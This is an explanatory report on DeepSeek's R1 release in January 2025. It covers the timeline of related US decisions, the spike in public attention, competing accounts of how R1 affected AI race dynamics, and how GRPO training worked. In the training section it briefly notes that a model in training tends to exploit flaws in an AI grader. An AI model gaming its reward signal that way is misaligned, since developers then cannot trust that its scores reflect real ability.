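# DeepSeek R1's January 2025 release and its effects on US–China AI competition

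## The release of DeepSeek R1 and the two weeks that followed

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and anyone may download it, modify it and build products on it for free. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. On 27 January, DeepSeek's phone app was the top free app in Apple's US store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value. People have since credited or blamed R1 for decisions about data centres, chip exports, AI rules, product launches and safety testing. Some of those decisions came before the release, one by only three days, and others came after it but before most people had heard of R1. The dates therefore help show which decisions R1 could have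 influenced.

### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou-based affiliate of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. Liang Wenfeng, the fund's founder, started DeepSeek as a side project in 2023, according to the Stanford researcher Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. He had been acquiring Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021. He hired mostly new and recent graduates of Chinese universities, and his stated goal was artificial general intelligence, software that can understand and learn tasks as a person does. Mok thinks it unlikely that the Chinese state planned DeepSeek's rise. The company was already known in China by January 2025 because its V2 model had set off a price war the year before with firms as large as Alibaba and ByteDance.

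R1 was built from V3, a conventional language model trained to imitate human writing. DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion at a time because it sends each piece of text through a few specialised parts (a design called mixture of experts). DeepSeek said training V3 cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

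DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 a further stage of training. OpenAI had shown with o1, in September 2024, how much a language model gains from working through a problem at length before answering. Developers produce this behaviour through reinforcement learning. They give the model a very large number of tasks, mostly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a computer program can check, and then adjust the model to make whatever led to right answers more likely. According to Mercer, Spillard and Martin's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3 without any worked examples. This produced a model called R1-Zero, whose score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek put some worked examples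 back into the training to produce R1. Early testers mostly placed R1 a little below o1, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*.

R1 is, strictly speaking, an open-weight model, although DeepSeek (2025) called it "fully open-source". The company published the trained parameters (the weights), so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, but it did not release the training data. For that reason, Mercer and colleagues do not count R1 as truly open source. The licence permits nearly any use, including commercial use. Once people have copies of the weights, DeepSeek cannot take the model back or stop them from retraining it.

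The same licence allows distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, a cheap way to pass on an ability that was expensive to create. DeepSeek used it to make six smaller models from R1, some of which fit on a personal computer. It had also distilled reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3, according to a passage of the V3 paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2024) in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. The two models were therefore developed together, and R1 was further along in December than its release date suggests. On 29 January OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission. Mercer and colleagues, writing a few days later, knew of no confirmation.

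American export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries, or require a licence for it. The United States restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a slowed version of its H100 chip that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 of them. A year later the United States restricted the H800 too. In January 2025 the chip Nvidia could still sell to China was the H20, which, as Mok explains, is worse for training models but can still run them.

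### The order of events

Two dates divide the events of that winter: 20 January, when DeepSeek released R1, and 27 January, when the wider public took notice.

| Date | Event | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of R1 on its website | Before R1 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 and the smaller o3-mini, successors to o1 and o1-mini | Before R1 |
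| 25–26 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3's weights, then the paper | Before R1 |
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration issues its "AI diffusion" rule on chip exports | Before R1 |
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek announces its free phone app | Before R1 |
| 17 January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that o3-mini will ship in about two weeks | Before R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | **DeepSeek releases R1** | |
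| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI | Same day |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI announces Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre company | Between release and 27 January |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a new executive order on AI | Between release and 27 January |
| 27 January 2025 | **DeepSeek's app leads the American chart; Nvidia's shares fall** | |
| 29 January 2025 | OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek distilled its models | After 27 January |
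| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | After 27 January, on a schedule from before R1 |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI announces Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks | After 27 January |

The chip rule came before R1. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, the text went on public display on 10 January. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) says that BIS issued the rule on 13 January and that it took effect that day, with compliance required from 15 May. The rule set country-by-country allocations of computing power, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it also put a new control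 on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which excludes models whose weights are published, as R1's were. Companies did not yet have to comply with the rule when the Trump administration took over.

OpenAI's o3-mini has the best-documented schedule. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December but opened it only to safety researchers (Fortune, 2024). Altman said the general release would come by the end of January (VentureBeat, *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3 mini*). On 17 January he wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks". Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025) reproduces the post, and Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) confirms its date. OpenAI (2025) released the model on 31 January, exactly two weeks after the post. The timetable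 was public before R1's release, although Mercer and colleagues call the o3-mini release a response to DeepSeek.

R1's release cannot have prompted a decision made before 20 January, but earlier competition, some of it from DeepSeek, could have. When DeepSeek (2024) put its preview on the web in November, it promised that open models would follow, and specialists paid attention. One forum user, who posted *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* that day, had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind the leaders and no longer knew what to think. A month later, Willison's live notes on the o3 announcement listed DeepSeek's preview among the rivals to o1, along with models from Google and from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. So OpenAI set its January date after three other developers had already shown reasoning models.

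It is harder to tell whether the American announcements of 20 to 23 January were responses to R1, which was out but little discussed outside the field. Trump took office on the day of the release and revoked Biden's AI order within hours. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) includes that order among 78 items, alongside measures on climate, immigration and oil leases, and the list is too long to have been compiled that afternoon. Stargate followed a day later. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to start at once, which the partners can hardly have agreed overnight.

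It is less clear whether R1 influenced the order of 23 January. R1 had been out for three days, long enough for a White House adviser to read about it and change a sentence, but the text published in the Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions neither China nor DeepSeek. The order instructed officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days, by late July. The public shock over R1 came after the order, but officials still had most of the 180 days left to write the plan when it began.

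FDD, a Washington research institute, thought in *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) that R1's release in Trump's first week looked like a calculated attempt to shake confidence in American AI. Mercer and colleagues report two other explanations for the timing, that DeepSeek meant to undercut Stargate and that Chinese developers were hurrying to publish before the Lunar New Year. The Stargate explanation fits the dates poorly, because OpenAI announced the project a day after R1's release. The holiday explanation seems more likely, since another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, and DeepSeek's offices were empty by the end of the month.

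### Why attention peaked a week late

People who work on AI noticed R1 at once, but most others did not until 27 January. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) followed 17 groups of users on the social network, six with some connection to AI and eleven from academic and professional fields, and identified every post that mentioned DeepSeek between 1 January and 1 March 2025. Mentions rose slightly after 20 January in the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. In the groups further away, mentions stayed largely flat for another week and then jumped.

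In the groups with enough posts for a reliable estimate, the share of users active in discussing DeepSeek peaked 1.3 to 2.9 days after the 27 January mark, in most cases after about a day and a half. Huynh and colleagues count a user as active for 24 hours after each post, so the posting itself must have peaked somewhat earlier, around 27 and 28 January. The peak was higher than for any other event across the five families of AI models they tracked up to August 2026. Discussion of DeepSeek then fell to a low level and stayed there.

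Huynh and colleagues also estimated the rate at which users began posting about DeepSeek on 27 January independently of the accounts they followed, and compared it with the rate in a quiet period. The rate was 19 times higher than usual among AI researchers, about 340 times among economists, and about 500 times among sociologists and anthropologists. The increase was probably smaller among AI researchers because they already talked about DeepSeek on ordinary days. The larger multiples start from very low rates, and only 5% of the economists and 3% of the sociologists and anthropologists ever posted about DeepSeek, against 11% of the AI researchers. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January based on app rankings, the stock market and press coverage, and then found that the posts fitted that date, though only for users of one network.

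R1 appealed to people with no professional interest in it partly because it was free to use. DeepSeek (2025) had advertised its phone app as free, with no advertisements or in-app purchases. R1 was available in the app from the day of release, according to the company statement translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. ChatGPT's free plan had no reasoning model until OpenAI added o3-mini on 31 January, so for many people R1 must have been the first model of this kind they had tried.

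Users could also read all of R1's intermediate steps, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's. Second Thoughts reported that people found this text fascinating and sometimes got more from it than from the answer. Mercer and colleagues add that the steps were often full of self-doubt, which struck users as honest and made them trust the system more.

Neither feature explains the delay, though, because DeepSeek's website had offered both since November. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* (2024) had already singled out the visible reasoning as a key difference from OpenAI. The phone app was new in January, and it included R1 from the 20th. An app takes some days to climb a download chart, and people who have never heard of AIME can understand a chart position. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025) reported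 that the app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January, and Mok counts 51 other countries where it also reached first place. Apple's store description still named V3 as the app's model, so many people who downloaded it may not have known R1 by name.

Press coverage built up over the same days. Fortune had written about DeepSeek during the week of the release, as its editor Nusca (2025) reminded readers on 28 January, but the sell-off turned a technology story into general news. NBC DFW reported Nvidia's loss as the largest one-day fall in value for any company in American history and attributed it to worry about competition from DeepSeek. American exchanges had been open for four days since R1's release without a similar fall, so investors were probably reacting to the attention the model was getting rather than to its existence, and their selling drew more attention to it. The chart position,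 the headlines and the fall in shares came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed, and Huynh and colleagues, who treat the day as a single event, do not try to separate them.

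## Three accounts of what the release changed, and how to test them

On Sunday 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares fell, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", according to Hetzner's *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (2025). He was comparing R1 to the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans responded to Sputnik by changing course in several fields at once, so the comparison is partly a prediction about what R1 would do. People who have written about R1's effects lean towards one of three views:

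- The shock account: R1 convinced Americans that they might lose to China, and this one belief pushed many decisions the same way.
- The continuity account: the decisions were already under way, and R1 gave the people who wanted them a better argument.
- The limited-effects account: R1 changed some decisions, but investors, officials and developers drew different lessons from it, so there was no general push.

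Few people hold any of these views in pure form. All three are partly about race intensity, or how strongly developers and governments believe that they will lose to a rival if they go slower. They are also about risky choices, meaning decisions that critics say raise the chance of accident, misuse or loss of control, such as releasing a model sooner, publishing its weights or dropping a safety rule. Supporters often dispute the criticism, so a choice called risky here was not necessarily a mistake.

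### What people meant by a Sputnik moment

Sputnik 1 weighed 184 pounds and did little except beep, as Andreessen's colleague Alex Rampell writes in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). The United States still responded on a large scale, and Americans landed on the Moon twelve years later. In The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*, the economist Sebastien Laye writes that the government set up NASA, passed the National Defense Education Act and spent more on science teaching.

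In 2025 people used "Sputnik moment" to mean either that a rival had overtaken the United States or that Americans were reacting as if one had. Most critics of the comparison argue against the first claim.

In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan points out that DeepSeek trained its models on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help. He adds that AI advances by many small steps, with Chinese and American developers borrowing from each other, so no single launch can show who has won. In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts sees little sign that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply the rest with more computing power. Laye objects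 that DeepSeek mainly reproduced existing abilities at a lower cost.

Roberts also describes two developments that would change his mind, and R1 was neither of them. China might gradually pull ahead by using cheap AI throughout its economy, which Americans would be slow to notice. Or Chinese researchers might succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies were spending everything on larger language models.

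The columnist Fareed Zakaria disagrees, and in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* he calls the episode bigger than Sputnik in some ways. DeepSeek was a private company, whereas Sputnik came from a state space programme, and few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one.

The critics are probably right that China had not overtaken the United States, but that is not evidence of how Americans reacted. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, writes that the Sputnik comparison reveals less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses. If so, a disproportionate reaction is even more likely. Concern for prestige can also produce such a reaction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by the political scientist Barnhart on how much prestige drove the space race, with possible parallels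 in AI. Some of the critics also wanted a response as large as the one to Sputnik. Atalan urged Washington to double down on AI infrastructure and open-source development, and Laye proposed an "Apollo Program for AI".

### The shock account

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave one of the fullest versions of the shock account. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee on 8 April that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry about such a surprise from China. Then, he said, "my worst fears came true". He also noted that Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus had all launched strong systems within two months of R1.

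Thierer drew an eight-part agenda from this. He wanted the United States to embrace open-source AI, expand its energy supply, attract foreign engineers, keep copyright and privacy rules balanced, and override or suspend state AI laws. He also wanted federal agencies to review rules that hold AI back, to get the staff and training to deal with new problems such as cyberattacks, and to defend free speech. In the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, he asked Democrats to give up their fearful language about AI, and Republicans to stop attacking large technology companies and relax their stance on skilled immigration.

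Thierer's list shows what a Sputnik-like effect would look like, with one event moving energy, immigration and regulation policy together, across party lines. But he was arguing for these changes, so his list is not evidence that any of them followed from R1. Some items, such as copyright, have so little to do with R1 that he probably wanted them anyway.

Rampell had similar hopes. He thought R1 could "light a fire under both government and private-sector actors alike", and he wanted open models and light regulation. The Biden administration had worried that China would copy American open models. Rampell took the release of a Chinese model that Americans wanted to copy as proof that the administration's policy had been counterproductive.

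Other people expect the same kind of push and fear it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), gives the most careful account of how it could happen. It describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can make itself safe by giving up safety oversight to win the AI race. In Abiri's account, once officials see AI as a contest for national survival, every month of extra speed matters more to them than any reduction in risk, and rules that slow development begin to look unpatriotic. Each government also assumes that its rivals think this way, so none of them will accept binding limits.

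The same reasoning can be used against almost any rule. An official who accepts it has grounds to oppose safety tests, licences, liability for harm and international agreements. That makes race intensity a plausible common cause, a factor that makes several outcomes more likely together. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear a race to the bottom in both laws and the safety practices those laws would govern, which could end with people losing control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

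According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- A burst of speed must produce a lead that lasts.
- Rules must slow development enough to matter.
- Getting there first must bring more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He argues that all of them are false. He uses R1 mainly against the assumption about lasting leads, as an example of how quickly rivals catch up. He dates the framing of AI as a race to 2022 and sees a version of it in Beijing too, where regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their generative AI rules in 2023. So Abiri explains how a shock could spread from one decision to another, but does not claim that R1 was such a shock.

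The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* (2025) comes closer to saying that R1 itself raised race intensity. It reports that the launch seems to have shocked investors and executives into seeing China as a true competitor. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had thought the United States was two to three years ahead. After R1, he spoke of a "turning point" and called for more American investment. If many people in his position revised their estimates this way, race intensity did rise. But The Diplomat stresses that technology executives have a financial interest in talking up the race, so their public statements may not reflect what they believed.

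### The continuity account

Schmidt was worried about China well before R1. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* includes his commission in a history of the AI race argument. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

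They date the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used this fear to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, Andreessen's firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm had been using much the same argument for at least a year when Andreessen and Rampell drew lessons from R1. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can push almost any proposal through by linking it to China.

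Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 was released, which fits this account well. R1 is very unlikely to have caused the decision, but it made the decision easier to defend. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right.

Transformer also describes how officials used the race argument to support opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify restricting China's access to advanced chips. Some of Trump's officials used it to promote exports of American chips and software, so that the world would depend on them. Since the argument fits both policies, it probably did not determine which one each administration chose. Something else must explain the choice, such as who held office and what they already believed.

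Competition between American companies is another possible explanation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the real race to artificial general intelligence is mostly among American companies. If that is right, OpenAI had reason to hurry because of Google and Anthropic, whatever DeepSeek did.

The continuity account has a gap. People had warned about China since 2017, but R1 could still have changed something, because a new event can help an old argument win. R1 may also have revived a worry that had faded. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, the prevailing view in 2018 was that China was beating the United States in AI, but later commentators put more weight on China's shortages of hardware and talent.

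Even a change in argument may do harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors think the story of a race to decisive dominance is largely wrong about China, whose government has mostly focused on using AI in its economy. They fear the story could become true if each side acts on it. In that case, even people who cited R1 only as a pretext may have intensified the race for everyone else.

### The limited-effects account

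Froman (2025), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked his colleagues there why people had reacted so strongly to the release and what it meant for competition with China. *DeepSeek*, published on 31 January, four days after the crash, collects their answers, which differed on the main lesson.

Kat Duffy thought American companies were too absorbed in building larger models, when most countries want cheap AI that works now. Sebastian Mallaby had dinner with academic machine learning scientists, who were excited and hoped DeepSeek's cheaper methods would let them test ideas they could not previously afford to try. Michael Horowitz concluded that being first may bring only a limited advantage with this generation of models.

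Rush Doshi described two camps on export controls. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek had secretly used advanced chips, so the controls still mattered. The "hypers" thought DeepSeek had got round the controls or innovated its way past them, so the controls were a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken the controls and that the facts might eventually justify strengthening them.

People who agreed that a Chinese company had caught up quickly and cheaply still drew different conclusions. Thierer concluded that the United States had to move faster. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy concluded that any lead is an illusion unless governments restrict research on the most powerful systems, and called for a global ban on dangerous work towards artificial general intelligence. A New York Times opinion piece, reprinted in The Nightly as *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden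 fell for*, concluded that nobody could ever have contained the technology.

By Abiri's reasoning, R1 should have weakened the case for racing, since a country gains little by giving up safety rules for a lead that lasts a few months. R1 may have led some people to believe less in the race.

Roberts says investors sold because DeepSeek seemed to show that good models needed less computing power than the market had assumed, and because American companies faced stronger Chinese competition than expected. He was much less sure about the economic effects than the geopolitical ones. Atalan thought demand for powerful chips would keep growing, because cheaper training would bring in more developers. An investor could therefore have responded to the news by selling Nvidia or by buying more of it.

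Policy direction was also unclear at first. *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (30 January 2025), by the law firm Mintz, reports that lawmakers and companies were asking for tighter chip controls, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal AI standards. Mintz could not tell whether the Trump administration would keep to the hands-off approach people expected or take a larger role.

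None of these writers states the limited-effects account in full. They show that opinions differed in the first weeks, but the account also needs evidence that decisions differed. People with different opinions can still make the same decision. For example, someone who thinks China is catching up and someone who thinks cheap AI will attract more users both have a reason to build data centres.

### Where the accounts disagree

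The three accounts give different answers to four questions.

| | Shock | Continuity | Limited effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was R1 news to the people making decisions? | Yes, it made China seem much closer | Not very, since they already talked of a race | Yes, but it told them different things |
| Did decisions change, or only the reasons given? | Decisions changed | Mostly the reasons | A few decisions changed |
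| Did the decisions move in the same direction? | Yes, towards speed | Perhaps, but they were already moving | No |
| Did the change last? | Yes | The race argument lasted, as it had before R1 | It depends on the decision |

R1 surprised some observers more than others. Specialists had been able to try the preview since November, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought DeepSeek's progress was roughly on trend. But Thierer, who follows AI policy professionally, was stunned. To explain a decision, we need to know whether R1 surprised the people who made it. A senator who had never heard of DeepSeek could change his vote because of R1 even if no engineer was surprised.

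A year later, opinions were still divided about how long the effect lasted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke at Davos of a "massive overreaction", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called the episode "more of a hiccup", though also a bit of a wake-up call. But Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* credits R1 with changing how large technology companies thought about AI, even though their shares had more than recovered. *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, describes a lasting change in China, where companies moved from asking whether they could build such models to asking how to build them well. These judgements are compatible, because a company's share price can recover while its strategy stays changed.

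### Why a common cause matters

If R1, or anything else, can push many risky choices in the same direction, the danger is greater than it looks to someone who considers each choice separately. An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference.

Illustration: race intensity is high with probability 0.5 and low otherwise. Three organisations each face one risky choice. Each makes it with probability 0.8 if race intensity is high and 0.2 if it is low, and apart from this they do not influence one another. The probability of any one choice is

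0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Someone who treats the three choices as independent would multiply 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and get 0.125 for the chance that all three happen. The true figure is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.256 + 0.004 = 0.26,

which is more than twice as high. The full distribution looks like this:

| Number of risky choices made | If independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
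| 1 | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.26 |

The average number of risky choices is 1.5 in both columns. But the organisations all make the same choice 52% of the time with the common cause, compared with 25% when they choose independently.

This matters most when one safeguard is meant to make up for another's failure. A government might accept hurried safety testing because the developer keeps its weights private and can withdraw a faulty model. That plan is much weaker if the pressure that shortens testing also leads the developer to publish the weights. In the illustration, after two of the risky choices, the probability of the third is about 0.76 instead of 0.5.

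A common cause can also make it less likely that all three organisations take their risks. Suppose fear of a rival makes the third organisation less likely to take its risk, perhaps because the risk is publishing weights and it does not want to help the rival. Its probability of taking the risk is then 0.2 when race intensity is high and 0.8 when it is low. Each organisation still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the chance that all three take their risks falls to 0.08, which is lower than if the choices were independent. We therefore need to know the direction of R1's effect on each decision, as well as how many decisions it affected.

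The continuity account also allows for a common cause. Race intensity may have been high for years and influencing many choices at once, with R1 adding little. The shock account adds that R1 raised race intensity. If R1 had raised the probability of high race intensity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance that all three risky choices were made would have risen from 0.26 to 0.41.

### Why one episode cannot measure a correlation

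Nobody can replace the invented numbers with real ones from R1 alone, because a correlation describes how outcomes vary together over many occasions, including some when race intensity was low, and R1 is only one occasion. If three risky choices all followed it, that would be weak evidence of a common cause, since the result is about twice as likely under the common cause in the illustration as under independence (0.26 against 0.125). Three unconnected choices that each had a probability of 0.9 would also all happen 73% of the time.

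R1 is also an unusual case, remembered because so much seemed to follow from it, unlike most releases that led to nothing and have been forgotten. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) adds a second case, Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot AI. This helps, but the second case is not independent of the first, since investors had already seen the effects of R1 when K3 appeared.

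There is a detailed record of particular decisions surrounding R1. Researchers can often find out who planned what, when they planned it and what reasons they gave. They can use this to determine whether R1 affected a given decision, and whether it affected several in the same way, but not to estimate a general rate.

### The tests

The simplest test is to check dates. R1 can't have caused a decision made before its release or too soon afterwards to have been a response to it. But a later date proves little on its own, because much that happened after January 2025 had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

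Plans made before the release are usually better evidence. A draft, budget or public promise shows roughly what would have happened without R1, so R1 can have changed no more than the difference between the plan and the result. OpenAI's public timetable for o3-mini is the clearest case so far.

The reasons people give for their decisions are useful evidence but easy to misread. According to The Diplomat, Senator Chuck Schumer said that this "Sputnik moment" was exactly why Congress needed to invest in AI, but he had favoured such investment before the release. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, telling Wall Street analysts that the "real lesson" was that "we are at war with China". A reason deserves more weight if it appears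 in a record from before the decision, or if the speaker had nothing to gain from giving it. Trump's order of 23 January does not mention the release, but that does not settle whether the release influenced it.

Supporters of tighter chip controls and supporters of looser ones both cited R1, so a mention of R1 does not show how it affected a decision. A test must compare each decision with what people had planned, to see whether they moved faster, shared more or accepted less oversight.

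Persistence is whether the change was still in place later, up to December 2026. The effect was temporary if a company rushed out one product and then returned to its old schedule, but it may last much longer if the company rewrote its rules for releasing models.

The hardest test is to rule out other causes. The new president had different views on regulation from his predecessor. OpenAI's o1 had already given every developer a reason to spend more on reasoning models, and American companies were competing with one another. Atalan also counts three other Chinese labs that claimed to match o1 before the Lunar New Year. If one of these factors would explain a decision just as well, R1 deserves less of the credit or blame.

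### The four verdicts

These tests lead to one of four verdicts on each decision:

- Initiated: nobody had visibly planned the decision before R1, and there is good evidence that people made it because of R1.
- Hastened: people had already planned it, and R1 led them to do it sooner.
- Justified: people had already made the choice, and R1 gave them an argument for it.
- Unaffected: R1 made no visible difference.

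Trump's revocation of Biden's order falls under "justified" because his officials later cited R1 to defend it. The release date of o3-mini was unaffected. But different parts of a decision may deserve different verdicts. For example, a company might launch a product on the planned day but cut its price because of a competitor.

"Justified" and "hastened" are sometimes hard to tell apart. R1 may give a plan's supporters a new argument that wins over someone who had been blocking it, which does more than help them explain the plan. Calling a decision "hastened" requires some sign that somebody changed their mind or that the timetable moved. "Unaffected" means only that the available evidence shows no effect, since companies and governments do not publish most of their discussions.

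If the shock account is right, R1 should have initiated or hastened several decisions, most of them favouring more speed or less caution. If R1 was merely used to justify most of the decisions, the continuity account is stronger. The limited-effects account predicts that R1 clearly initiated or hastened a few decisions, in different directions, and had no effect on many others. Different accounts may be right in different areas, because the people who set chip policy, build data centres and test models for safety are mostly different people with different reasons to care about DeepSeek.

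## What R1 showed about cost and about the gap between American and Chinese models

DeepSeek spent about $6 million on the final training run of V3, a figure it published a month before R1's release. In January 2025 many people mistook this for the full cost of building a leading model. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, although R1 matched o1 on many tests and many people concluded at the time that China had caught up with the United States.

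### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained V3's base model to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. The base model could already solve some hard problems, scoring 15.6% on the AIME mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning then made it solve such problems more often.

DeepSeek's researchers had devised their own method for this, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). According to the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step for R1-Zero worked as follows:

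1. The model writes 16 separate answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gives every answer a reward. A mathematics answer earns 1 if the final result matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, and code has to pass a set of tests. Answers also earn a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers.
3. The program compares each answer with the others to the same question and calculates its "advantage".
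4. An update makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write the rest. A cap on each update, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, keep the training stable.

The advantage of answer *i* in a group of *G* answers is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (a measure of how much they vary):

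A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, ignoring the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Useful questions are therefore hard ones that the model still sometimes gets right.

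An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well a half-written answer will turn out. This model is usually about as large as the first, so training it takes a lot of compute, and the prediction is especially difficult when the first model may start again to correct a mistake. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same question.

DeepSeek also avoided using an AI model to grade the reasoning tasks, because a model in training tends to exploit the grader's flaws. It left out mathematical proofs, which a simple program could not check.

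R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in Nature that September. The figure circulating in early 2025 was 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%.

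The answers also grew longer, and R1-Zero increasingly checked its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000, which DeepSeek describes as an "aha moment". DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and scores jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain part of the change. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, so R1-Zero's training probably strengthened habits the base model already had.

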